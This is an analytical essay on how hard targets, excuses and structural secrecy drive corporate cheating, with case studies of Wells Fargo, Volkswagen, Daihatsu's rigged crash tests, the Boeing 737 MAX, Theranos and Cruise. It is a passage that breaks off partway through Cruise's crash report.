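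Critics of goal setting worry about cases like that of the retailer Sears, which in the early 1990s set difficult goals for the service advisers at its car repair shops. California regulators investigated and found that the shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90% of the time. As Schweitzer and colleagues recount, the company's chairman admitted that the way it set goals had "created an environment where mistakes did occur".

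Locke and Latham objected that the critique relied heavily on anecdotes, and in the title of their reply they asked whether goal setting's attackers had "abandoned good scholarship". In the subtitle of a second reply, published in *Science and Ethics*, Latham and Locke (2009) asked what should count as evidence against the use of goal setting. That's a fair question, since well-known scandals, like court files, leave out the companies that set hard goals and stayed honest. In *Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, the critics compared goals to a potent medication, which can help but needs careful prescription and close monitoring.

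The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest. In the 2004 experiment, a manager who saw only the answer sheets would think the paid goal had raised the success rate from 13.5% to 33.3%, or about 20 percentage points. The true rise was about 12 points, so more than a third of the apparent improvement was false. For the unpaid goal, the claimed rise was about four points and the true rise was one point. Goals can therefore improve performance and also lead managers who rely on employees' reports to overestimate the improvement.

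### Which companies offend

In *Investigating the role of organizational culture in corporate scandals*, Reader and Gillespie studied 218 large European companies to see whether pressure to meet targets was linked to scandals. They collected reviews that employees had posted on Glassdoor in 2016 and 2017, and used a language model to score how close the wording was to terms such as "pressure", "targets" and "ruthless". They then searched the news from January 2018 to June 2020 and found scandals at 48 of the companies.

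The odds of a scandal were about three times as high for each standard deviation of extra target-pressure language (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 6.3), after adjusting for revenue, number of employees and broad business sector. Scandals listed on Wikipedia showed a similar pattern, but Google searches for a company's name and "scandal" did not. The search measure was crude, and picked up old scandals and a product line called "scandal". In the highest-scoring passages, some employees described targets as impossible and said people "get fired or pilloried for raising objections".

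Part of the association may come from banking. Half of the 32 financial companies in the sample had a scandal, compared with 17% of the other companies. The sector adjustment put banks in the same group as makers of consumer goods. The scoring terms also included "bonus" and "bonuses", which people in finance probably use more than most. Reader and Gillespie describe their result as an association, not proof of cause, and note that unhappy employees may be overrepresented on Glassdoor.

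Strain theory seems to suggest that struggling companies should be most likely to break the law. Jared Harris and Philip Bromiley found some support for this in 2007, when they compared companies that had restated their accounts with similar companies that had not. Misreporting was more likely when a company was doing badly relative to its peers, and when stock options made up a large share of the chief executive's pay. But in 2010 Yuri Mishina and colleagues found that large American manufacturers doing unusually well were also more likely to break the law.

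The two findings are compatible if people judge results against what they expected. After five years of 15% growth, investors and managers may treat an honestly reported 8% as a failure, so a successful company can be under strain too. Mishina and colleagues also suggested that success can make managers overconfident. The two studies covered different kinds of offense, and both could count only offenses that were detected.

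### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, was a high performer with this problem. It told investors that its success came from "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers, and regularly published the average number of products per household. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), written by the bank's independent directors, describes how the retail division, the Community Bank, set sales goals that its own leaders called "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Managers ranked branches against each other every day, and some called their subordinates several times a day to check on sales. In Los Angeles, district managers dressed in costumes and formed a line, and each manager had to run past them to a whiteboard and report a sales figure.

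Wells Fargo staff opened accounts without customers' permission and forged their signatures. Employees got credit for a new account only if it contained money, so some moved money into it from the customer's other accounts. The bank also surveyed customers about their experience, so some employees replaced customers' phone numbers with false ones. A 2016 settlement put the number of unauthorized accounts at as many as 2.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, Wells Fargo admitted opening millions of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016.

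This cheating apparently did little to raise the number of products per household, the figure that investors saw. The directors' consultants calculated that removing the unfunded and potentially unauthorized accounts identified for 2011 to 2015 would have lowered it by at most 0.04 in any quarter, from a little over six. The company later admitted to a "substantial" effect, but its admissions also cover products that customers had agreed to and never used. The national average hardly mattered to a branch employee, since a few fake accounts could be enough to meet that day's quota.

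In 2004, an investigations manager at Wells Fargo wrote in a memo that cases of "gaming", the bank's word for faking sales, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. He reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs. He recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals and stop threatening to fire people who missed them. The memo reached the chief auditor and several others, but the directors found no evidence that it went further.

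In its settlement with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that the division's leaders had known since as early as 2002 that staff were cheating because of the goals. The leaders still raised the sales plans nearly every year through 2013. In October 2012, the division's risk officer asked a colleague why the division's head was putting together "a plan that we know isn't attainable". The colleague replied that the head was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". Past cheating made the goals even harder to meet, because the leaders based each plan on the previous year's sales and rarely subtracted the fake ones.

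Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations, almost all of them in the branches, but kept its sales goals. When its chief executive, John Stumpf, learned in 2013 that the division that ran the branches was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for these violations, he took it as a sign that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only those who had been caught, and the bank dismissed a different 1% each year. Stumpf later told Congress that he was "fully accountable" for the unethical sales practices.

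The directors concluded that the root cause was the division's sales culture and performance management system, combined with aggressive management. They also blamed a decentralized structure that gave the division's leaders too much autonomy. They accused Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, of resisting scrutiny and playing down the problem. Her lawyers said they "strongly disagree" with the report, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal*. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination.

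The directors had an obvious interest in how the report treated the board. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) complained that the report ignored the board's central role, with minor exceptions. The directors did concede that the board should have centralized risk management earlier, demanded more concrete plans from management and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt. Their conclusion about the sales goals has better support, because the bank admitted much the same thing to prosecutors in 2020 as part of a $3 billion settlement.

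The bank's data also fit strain theory fairly well. Quarterly allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in mid-2007 to 1,469 in late 2013. The share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The bank began to ease its goals in 2013, and by 2016 that share was above 95% and allegations had fallen by about a third. However, the bank also watched its staff more closely after the Los Angeles Times exposed the cheating in late 2013, so the lower goals may not explain all of the improvement. There is also some support for Sutherland, since the directors' lawyers found that improper sales techniques had moved between branches when employees did.

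### Targets that are less likely to lead to cheating

Hard goals are more likely than easy ones to lead to cheating, but the type of goal matters too. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) compared outcome goals, which ask people to reach a result, with learning goals, which ask them to work out how to do something. For a bank branch, an outcome goal might be thirteen sales a day, and a learning goal to find out why customers abandon new accounts. Outcome goals increased unethical behavior because people became preoccupied with avoiding failure, and harder goals made this worse. Learning goals reduced unethical behavior without reducing performance.

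The penalty for missing a target probably does more to make people cheat than the bonus for meeting it. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on Wells Fargo employees who had left after misconduct investigations, and found that these employees often blamed sales pressure and only occasionally mentioned bonuses. People who have been caught may rather blame fear than admit greed, but the 2004 memo had also cited fear of dismissal. Removing the threat wouldn't stop all cheating, since some students in the anagram experiment lied even though they had nothing to fear.

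Employees also need to be able to tell a manager that a target is unrealistic and be believed. Several of Wells Fargo's regional leaders complained about their goals, but the division's senior leaders assumed they were haggling for easier ones. Managers who treat every objection as a negotiating tactic cannot learn from objections which goals are impossible.

When pay jumps at a threshold, some people will fall just short of it. In early 2012 a Wells Fargo banker could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for about nine sales a day, $500 for about eleven, and $800 for thirteen. The experiments suggest that bankers would be most tempted to invent a sale when they were just below one of these thresholds. Paying a little more for every sale would remove the thresholds, but it would still reward fake sales.

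Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that goals may not increase cheating much where other people can see the results and hold employees accountable. Whether this holds depends on how hard the results are to fake. For example, Wells Fargo's employees could satisfy the deposit rule by moving a customer's money between accounts, and Volkswagen's cars passed the official test in the regulator's laboratory.

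## How cheating becomes routine in an organization

Pressure to meet targets may explain why people first cheat, but it doesn't explain why others continue after the pressure eases. Volkswagen kept cheating even in cars with better equipment, and some of the people who approved it had joined long after the original decision. In normalization, people inside an organization come to treat a rule violation as ordinary work.

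### How newcomers inherit a practice

The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand argued in 2003 that three processes make corruption normal, and each strengthens the others. People build the practice into their routines and carry it out without thinking much about whether it is right (institutionalization). They make excuses for it (rationalization), and they train new colleagues to do and accept it (socialization). In the University of Arkansas's *Business As Usual*, Anand says the behavior usually "creeps up on people" who did not set out to be corrupt.

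One sign that cheating has become routine is that employees record it in ordinary paperwork. The summary of the *Investigation Report* by Daihatsu's Independent Third-Party Committee (2023) describes a crash test in which sensors were supposed to trigger a car's airbags. The airbag controller wasn't ready, so staff at the Japanese carmaker filled in a test request form asking for a timer to set off the airbags instead. They probably wouldn't have put this on a form if they had expected colleagues to be shocked.

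The other two processes are easier to see at a company that was doing nothing illegal. In *Trusted to Deceive*, Jenkins and Delbridge (2016) studied a British firm they called VoiceTel, whose receptionists answered the phone for other businesses and pretended to be in those businesses' offices. A receptionist might tell a caller that the client had "just popped away from his desk". The researchers interviewed 48 receptionists, and 30 of them discussed lying as part of the job.

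Most employees found the lying strange and demanding at first, but they learned to do it well, and many came to enjoy it. Job candidates spent part of their assessment day sitting with working receptionists, who then told managers whether each candidate would fit in. One receptionist said the lying was "bred into you from the beginning". The receptionists also shared the excuse that lying protected their clients and gave them good service. The owners had built the business on this deception but left the receptionists to work out with each client how much to lie.

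VoiceTel had little of the fear that Wells Fargo's staff described. Its owners did not track how long calls took, and they gave employees interest-free loans. So lying can apparently become normal without threats or impossible targets. But this was a mild lie, and staff who were willing to lie about a cup of tea might have refused to falsify a safety test. Jenkins and Delbridge had also not planned to study lying, so they had to rely on what employees remembered about how they started lying.

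### The excuses people make

The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza noticed in 1957 that young offenders often agreed that stealing was wrong but had reasons why the rule did not apply this time. Sykes and Matza called these reasons techniques of neutralization. They are excuses, made before or after the act, that let people break a rule they still accept.

Suppose a laboratory technician runs out of time and copies last year's test result into this year's report. The technician could use any of Sykes and Matza's five techniques to justify this.

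| Neutralization | What the technician might say |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | "They gave me two days for a five-day test." |
| Denying injury | "The part hasn't changed, so the result would have been the same." |
| Denying the victim | "This customer haggled us down to nothing and is getting what it paid for." |
| Condemning the critics | "The inspectors cut more corners than we do." |
| Appealing to a higher loyalty | "If we miss the date, my whole team suffers." |

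Later criminologists added other justifications. Van Rooij and Fine (2018), in *Toxic Corporate Culture*, mention the claim that breaking the rules was necessary, the claim that everyone does it, and the belief that good deeds can offset bad ones. They cite the journalist Jack Ewing's account of a meeting at which Volkswagen engineers debated the defeat device. Some pointed out the legal risk, and others replied that many carmakers did the same and that Volkswagen had to keep up.

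Researchers usually hear such excuses after an offender has been caught, so they can't easily tell whether the excuse helped the person cheat or only made them feel better afterwards. Niven and Healy's anagram experiment suggests that the excuse can come first, because a goal increased cheating only among people already prone to moral justifications. An excuse is probably more dangerous when a group shares it. Anand, Ashforth and Joshi argue in *Business as usual* that newcomers learn the excuses along with the practice. A new technician would then hear the excuse that the part hasn't changed before having any reason to feel guilty.

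### When the moral question disappears

People who make excuses for cheating still recognize that it needs excusing. In 2004 the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick described ethical fading, in which people stop noticing that a decision has a moral side. The technician thinks about getting the file ready by Friday and no longer considers whether copying the result is dishonest.

Tenbrunsel and Messick thought that euphemisms help cheating become routine. Dialogue Review's *How unethical practice is normalized* gives the example of calling price fixing "stabilizing markets". Audi's "acoustic function" was named for engine noise, not for the emissions test it was allegedly built to cheat. A bland name can also hide something from outsiders, so it doesn't prove that the people using it had stopped seeing the problem.

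In an earlier experiment, published in 1999, Tenbrunsel and Messick asked volunteers to play factory managers who had agreed to run expensive equipment that cleaned up their emissions. Some faced a small chance of a modest fine if they broke the agreement, while others faced no fine. Those who could be fined broke the agreement more often and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. A weak penalty may therefore be worse than none, because it encourages people to consider what cheating would cost them instead of whether it is wrong.

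People may also stop seeing a moral question gradually, as small offenses make slightly larger ones seem unremarkable. David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues tested this in *The Slippery Slope* (2015) by giving people problems to solve over three rounds and letting them earn more by cheating. For one group, the reward per problem rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. About half of this group cheated in the first round and about 60% in the last. In another group, which was offered $2.50 without the gradual increase, only about 30% cheated.

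Both groups could gain the same amount in the final round, so the important comparison is between the first group's 60% and the other group's 30%. The rise within the first group, from about 50% to 60%, was small. Across four studies, people on the gradual path cheated more partly because they found it easier to justify what they were doing. Prompting people to be careful and avoid mistakes weakened the effect.

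In these experiments, the same person took every step, for small sums of money, whereas in a company different people may take each step, years apart. An engineer who joins late may only be asked to improve an existing function, which probably feels less serious than inventing it. Any ethical fading at Volkswagen did not affect everyone, since some employees objected to the steering-wheel check after the company had been cheating for years.

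### Challenger and structural secrecy

The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Evidence of a problem with the O-rings dated back to 1977, according to van Rooij and Fine.

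Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, although she initially suspected that they had broken them to keep to the launch schedule. When engineers found O-ring damage after a flight, they analyzed it, decided that the risk was acceptable and recorded that decision through NASA's official procedures. The shuttle flew again and came back safely, which seemed to confirm their decision. The next time they found damage, they could compare it with damage they had already accepted, although the original design had not allowed for any.

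The Challenger engineers did not think they were breaking any rules, so Vaughan's theory explains mistakes better than fraud. Van Rooij and Fine also apply her term to Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, but it fits those companies less well. The Volkswagen engineer who wrote that Audi's function could "absolutely not be used" knew what was wrong with it. Whether people hid what they were doing helps distinguish fraud from mistakes. NASA's engineers presented the O-ring damage at formal reviews, whereas Volkswagen's supervisors told engineers to destroy the document that explained the software.

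Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", applies more easily to fraud. It describes how an organization can keep people from understanding a problem even when nobody is trying to hide it. Specialists each work on one part, and their reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the company's recommendation to wait. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

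Similarly, Wells Fargo's human resources department treated fake accounts as a matter of training and pay, while its employment lawyers worried about lawsuits from the people the bank fired. According to a Fortune article that van Rooij and Fine quote, "no one looked for the root cause". Dividing a problem among departments in this way makes it harder to prove that a developer knowingly released a deceptive system. An executive who saw only a one-page summary may not have known about the deception, or may have preferred not to know more.

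### What BP, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo had in common

Van Rooij and Fine compared Volkswagen and Wells Fargo with the oil company BP. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. In 2010, an accident on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 more and caused the largest oil spill in US history.

BP ordered cuts of 25% across the company in 1999 and again in 2004. In 1999, 77 workers in Alaska wrote to the chief executive, John Browne, that anything they said was "filtered on the way up to a version of 'can do sir'". He did not reply, and a month later he announced another $4 billion in cuts. In 2004, the new manager of the Texas City refinery gave executives a report titled "Texas City is Not a Safe Place to Work" and asked for more money, but they refused. After the explosion there the following March, BP's internal investigation blamed low-level employees for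 overfilling and overheating a piece of equipment. After the 2010 spill, Browne's successor, Tony Hayward, told Congress it was "too early to reach conclusions" about whether the company had cut corners.

The three companies were organized differently. Volkswagen concentrated power in its chief executive. BP at one point had more than 300 business units with their own targets, and Wells Fargo's divisions also ran themselves. Yet in all three, employees who objected to the targets could not get them changed. This suggests that centralizing or decentralizing a company will not by itself make its managers listen to such objections.

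Van Rooij and Fine list the processes that they think made these cultures toxic:

- The company and its employees are under strain.
- Leaders set targets that are risky or unachievable.
- Managers make it hard to disagree.
- The company tolerates violations, which gives people the opportunity to commit more.
- Rule-breaking spreads until it seems normal.
- Leaders shift blame away from the company.
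- They make excuses that reduce the company's guilt and make the offense seem legitimate.
- The company preaches values that its employees can see it ignoring, which makes the rules themselves seem less legitimate.

The last of these has some experimental support. Kees Keizer and colleagues put up signs forbidding things such as littering. The signs helped where people were already obeying the rule. But where people could see that others had broken it, a sign made them more likely to break it themselves. A code of conduct might backfire in the same way in an office where everyone knows about the cheating.

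The list as a whole has weaker support. Van Rooij and Fine chose three companies that had already had scandals and relied mainly on journalism, official reports and court records. They say they aimed to illustrate theories, not to test them. Companies that never had a scandal may share many of these traits. Descriptions of a corrupt culture can also make people sound more unanimous than they were. New York's attorney general said that investigators had not found "one email" at Volkswagen suggesting that the company should stop. Volkswagen's later plea described such an email, written in May 2006.

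The comparison does help explain why cheating is hard to remove. In 2002 Wells Fargo discovered that every employee at a Colorado branch had been involved in defrauding customers. It decided to fire them all, then had to rehire some because it could not run the branch without them. The bank abolished its sales targets after the scandal, but managers still asked employees how many products they had sold and informally pushed them to reach a certain number.

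### Daihatsu's safety tests

Daihatsu makes small cars and is wholly owned by Toyota. In April 2023 someone inside the company told an outside body about rigged crash tests, according to the full *Investigation Report* (2023). Daihatsu confirmed that staff had cut notches into the back of a door panel so that it would not break into sharp edges during a side-impact test. The cars it sold did not have these notches. This first disclosure covered 88,123 vehicles. On May 15 the company appointed the committee that produced the report, made up of two lawyers and a former transport ministry official. Four days later Daihatsu admitted that for another test it had submitted results from the left side of a car as if they came from the right, and asked the committee to look for similar cases.

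The committee found 174 more violations, the oldest from 1989. In 143 of them, staff put false information in the test reports they submitted for approval. They tampered with the car or the test equipment in 28 cases and manipulated the original data in three. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reported that the violations affected 25 categories of test, 64 models and three engines. Daihatsu's staff changed the test or the report themselves, whereas Volkswagen's cars detected when they were being tested.

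Some of the cheating was barely necessary. In one pedestrian safety test, the impact was faster than the rules allowed, which made the test harder to pass. The car passed anyway, and the authorities might have accepted the result. But an employee recorded a lower speed to avoid explaining the discrepancy.

The committee blamed extremely tight schedules above all. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and it planned on the assumption that nothing would go wrong. When design work ran late, the sales date stayed fixed, which left less time for the certification tests at the end. Crash tests destroy the car, and cost-cutting limited the number of cars available, so testers often felt they had only one chance. Colleagues in other departments assumed that every car would pass. The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, described the attitude to AFP as "No failure can be forgiven" (*Toyota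 subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*).

The testers could not expect much help from their managers, who did not know the certification work or what was happening in the test area. Employees thought reporting a problem would not solve it, so they dealt with it themselves. According to GoAuto's *safety standards falsified at daihatsu*, Kanji Nakayama, the former ministry official on the committee, blamed a lack of *genchi genbutsu*, Toyota's principle of going to see for yourself. The committee found that, with a few exceptions, the people involved ranked no higher than group leader, and it found no sign that more senior managers had ordered or knowingly tolerated the cheating.

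This looks like structural secrecy, but the secrecy also made cheating easy. From 2013 the safety department carried out many of the crash tests, wrote up the results and prepared the documents for the authorities. Nobody outside the department checked those documents against the test results.

Vaughan's theory explains only part of what happened. Some employees did not clearly understand the regulations and repeated questionable methods inherited from their predecessors. But the people who used the airbag timer knew the rules required the car to trigger its own airbags. They weighed this against the schedule and told themselves the car was safe, which is a denial of injury. The committee thought staff had gradually lost the ordinary sense that they must not put false information in an official document, which is close to ethical fading.

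The violations became more common from 2014, and the committee linked this to the push for faster development. But older evidence is more likely to have been lost, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. The committee also had no power to compel anyone to talk, and employees who had cheated had an obvious reason to blame the schedule. Although Daihatsu had appointed the committee, it blamed the company's executives before the employees, because the executives had pushed for speed without considering that this might lead to cheating. It let Daihatsu check the factual chapters in advance, but not the chapters on causes and remedies.

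Daihatsu and Toyota said they knew of no accidents caused by the falsification, AFP reported. The committee left it to Daihatsu to determine whether the affected cars met the legal standards. The car in the company's May disclosure passed when the side-impact test was repeated on the correct side. Kaiami said he did not believe Toyota was responsible. Japan's transport ministry later ordered Daihatsu to correct its procedures, and Toyota promised to help it change its management and culture. Daihatsu now marks the anniversary of the committee's report as "Fresh Start Day", according to Toyota Times, Toyota's own news outlet. Its president has asked all employees to pledge to prevent a recurrence.

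Daihatsu's leaders could have eased the pressure before the scandal. After problems with several certification documents in 2019 and 2020, two departments told a meeting that included top management that the development schedule needed to be longer, and the company added two weeks. Employees used the internal reporting system 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023. Some reports suggested underlying causes, but the committee found none that pointed to the cheating itself. In 2022, the company sent about 60% of the cases it investigated back to the department where the problem had occurred.

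## Launching a product known to be faulty

Volkswagen's engineers set out to cheat a test, but a company can also end up with a deceptive product that nobody planned. Its staff build something in good faith, discover late that it doesn't do what they have told others it does, and release it or keep it in service without correcting the claim. This is probably more common, because it mostly requires people to say nothing, though nobody has counted the cases. Boeing, Theranos and Cruise each reached a point at which telling the truth would have harmed them far less than it did later.

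### Boeing and the pilots' training

In 2011 Boeing began developing the 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Before US airlines could fly it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the plane was airworthy and how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Separate FAA groups made these two decisions, using information from separate teams at Boeing.

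The training group could choose any level of pilot training from A to E. Pilots could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet. Level D generally meant a session in a multimillion-dollar full-flight simulator, and an airline could lose revenue while its pilots trained. In a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice in January 2021, Boeing admitted that one of its stated objectives in designing the plane was for pilots to need no more than Level B. The technical pilot who led the team dealing with the training group wrote in December 2014 that "if we lose Level B", the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". He imagined people saying he had cost Boeing tens of millions of dollars. That may have been an underestimate, since the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that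 Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training.

The MAX had larger engines than the older 737, which made its nose pitch up during a sharp, corkscrew-like turn at high speed. Passenger flights would not normally make this turn, but the plane had to handle it properly to be certified. So Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. At first MCAS could activate only in that turn, at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing employees described MCAS this way to the FAA's training group in June 2015.

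Boeing later extended MCAS down to about 20% of the speed of sound, so that it covered nearly all the plane's speed range, including the speeds around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the training group. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B, still believing that MCAS operated only in the high-speed turn.

On November 15, 2016, the lead technical pilot was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case".

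That was a fair description of what they had told the FAA in the past, but it did not excuse what they did next. Both men now knew that the training group had relied on outdated information, and Boeing admitted that they understood they were responsible for updating it. A senior engineer confirmed to the lead pilot that MCAS could activate outside the high-speed turn. On November 17 the FAA sent them a draft of its training report. Five days later the lead pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS because it was "outside normal operating envelope". The FAA had agreed to this earlier, when the reason was true. He reminded the agency of the deletion in January. The FAA published the report in July 2017 with Level B training, and neither the report nor the pilots' manuals mentioned MCAS.

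That week in November was the last time Boeing could have disclosed the expansion with little harm to itself. The FAA was still drafting its report, no airline was flying the plane, and the two pilots could truthfully have said that they had only just found out. Disclosure still carried a risk, because the FAA might have asked for simulator training. A few days earlier, the lead pilot had written that telling the regulators about another possible change to the flight controls "would be a huge threat" to Level B. Disclosing the expansion when Boeing's engineers made it would have done even less harm, if that was before the FAA had chosen a training level. But the people who knew about it then were talking to the airworthiness group, and the team that talked to the training group apparently didn't know. This is the structural secrecy that Vaughan described, and it was present at both Boeing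 and the FAA.

A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed on October 29, 2018, after MCAS activated during the flight, killing all 189 people on board. The second pilot, who by then led Boeing's technical team, told the FAA that he had not known about the expansion of MCAS, and Boeing admits that this misled the agency. The following March, MCAS activated again on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

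### Two accounts of Boeing, and the end of the criminal case

The statement of facts describes a conspiracy between two Boeing employees that began in November 2016. Boeing admitted that they knew the regulator had been given the wrong description of MCAS, but not that either of them knew the system could bring down a plane. Neither employee signed the statement. Prosecutors later charged one of the two, lead pilot Mark Forkner. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept information from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

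Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed many more people. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists their main themes, including production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design and a "culture of concealment". The report itself describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification and training. It also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. If this account is right, the habit of playing down MCAS was years old by the time of the pilots' chat, and other people at Boeing had reason to worry about safety as well as paperwork.

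The two accounts are largely compatible, because prosecutors needed a charge they could prove against identifiable people, while the committee wanted to know why the planes crashed. The committee's report is weaker evidence of anyone's guilt, because the Democratic majority's staff wrote it and no court tested its findings. Boeing responded that it had learned "many hard lessons" from the accidents and from its own mistakes.

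The criminal case against Boeing is over unless the company breaks its latest agreement. The 2021 deal postponed the prosecution on condition that Boeing improve its compliance program. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had failed to do so, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Judge Reed O'Connor then rejected a plea deal. In 2025 prosecutors agreed not to prosecute, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Under this agreement, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reports.

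Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Insurance Journal reports, but said he had no authority to reject it. The victims' families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that in May the court refused to rehear the case.

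### Theranos and other companies' machines

Unlike Boeing, which concealed a feature of a working airliner, Theranos promised a product it did not yet have. The Californian start-up, founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003, said its small analyzer could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. By 2010 it was pitching this to the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which agreed to offer the tests in its stores.

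Much of what followed appears in a 2018 complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Holmes and Theranos settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations, while Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, contested them. According to the complaint, it became clear in 2013 that the analyzer would not be ready for the launch in Walgreens stores that September, so Theranos's staff modified other companies' commercial machines to process fingertip samples. The SEC alleged that Theranos's own device only ever performed about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered. The company ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines or sent them to outside laboratories.

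Investors and partners were paying for a new invention and had been led to believe that it was running the tests. Using another company's analyzer is not dishonest in itself, since nearly all laboratories do it. Small samples also had to be diluted for the modified analyzers, so patients could not assume that the results were as reliable as those of an ordinary blood test.

Some staff objected before the launch. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, testified at Holmes's trial that he asked her to delay it because the tests were not ready. Surekha Gangakhedkar, a senior scientist, testified that she resigned that September because she was unhappy about using the company's device on patients. After the launch, Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory worker, saw the device repeatedly fail quality checks. So Holmes had been warned, although being told that the tests weren't ready is not quite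 the same as being told that they didn't work.

Theranos's demonstrations are harder to explain as optimism. The SEC alleged that staff took visiting investors' blood, made it appear that the company's device would analyze it, and then sometimes ran the sample on another company's machine. Prosecutors also showed jurors an email about demonstration software that hid the device's errors from the person watching. Someone had to write that software, so in this respect Theranos resembles Volkswagen more than Boeing.

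Holmes testified that she believed in the technology and relied on what her scientists told her. She said she kept the modified machines secret because competitors could have copied the changes. That concern could explain why Theranos didn't publish the details, but it is a poor reason for letting Walgreens and investors believe that the company was using its own device, since Theranos could have asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, and a separate jury convicted Balwani of both.

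The summer of 2013, when no Walgreens customer had yet received a result, was the last time Theranos could have admitted with limited damage that its device wasn't ready. It could have told Walgreens that it would start with modified commercial machines and move tests to its own device as each became ready. Walgreens might have delayed the launch or renegotiated, and Theranos could have lost money it was counting on. Theranos then raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, many of whom would have had grounds to demand their money back if they had learned the truth. In 2016, after government inspectors found serious problems in its laboratory, Theranos voided two years of results from its device.

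### What Cruise left out of its crash report

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the most detailed account, a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

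Early news stories left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise for the whole accident. Cruise had a 14-second video proving otherwise, and its executives spent much of the night working out how to use it. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the Cruise car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. By 7 a.m. more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, had been in meetings where this was discussed. But the communications team kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately". The team's head argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

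Cruise's employees took their duty to regulators more seriously. At a meeting to prepare for a call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a company lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. If NHTSA didn't ask, they planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The video kept freezing during the call, so the regulators never saw the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Another company lawyer wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions after receiving the complete version. Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 that afternoon.

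About an hour later, the company filed its first written report, which had to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal wrote it and later said he had not known about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to the two lawyers just mentioned, who did know. The reviewers' changes included replacing "launching the pedestrian" with "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody added the dragging.

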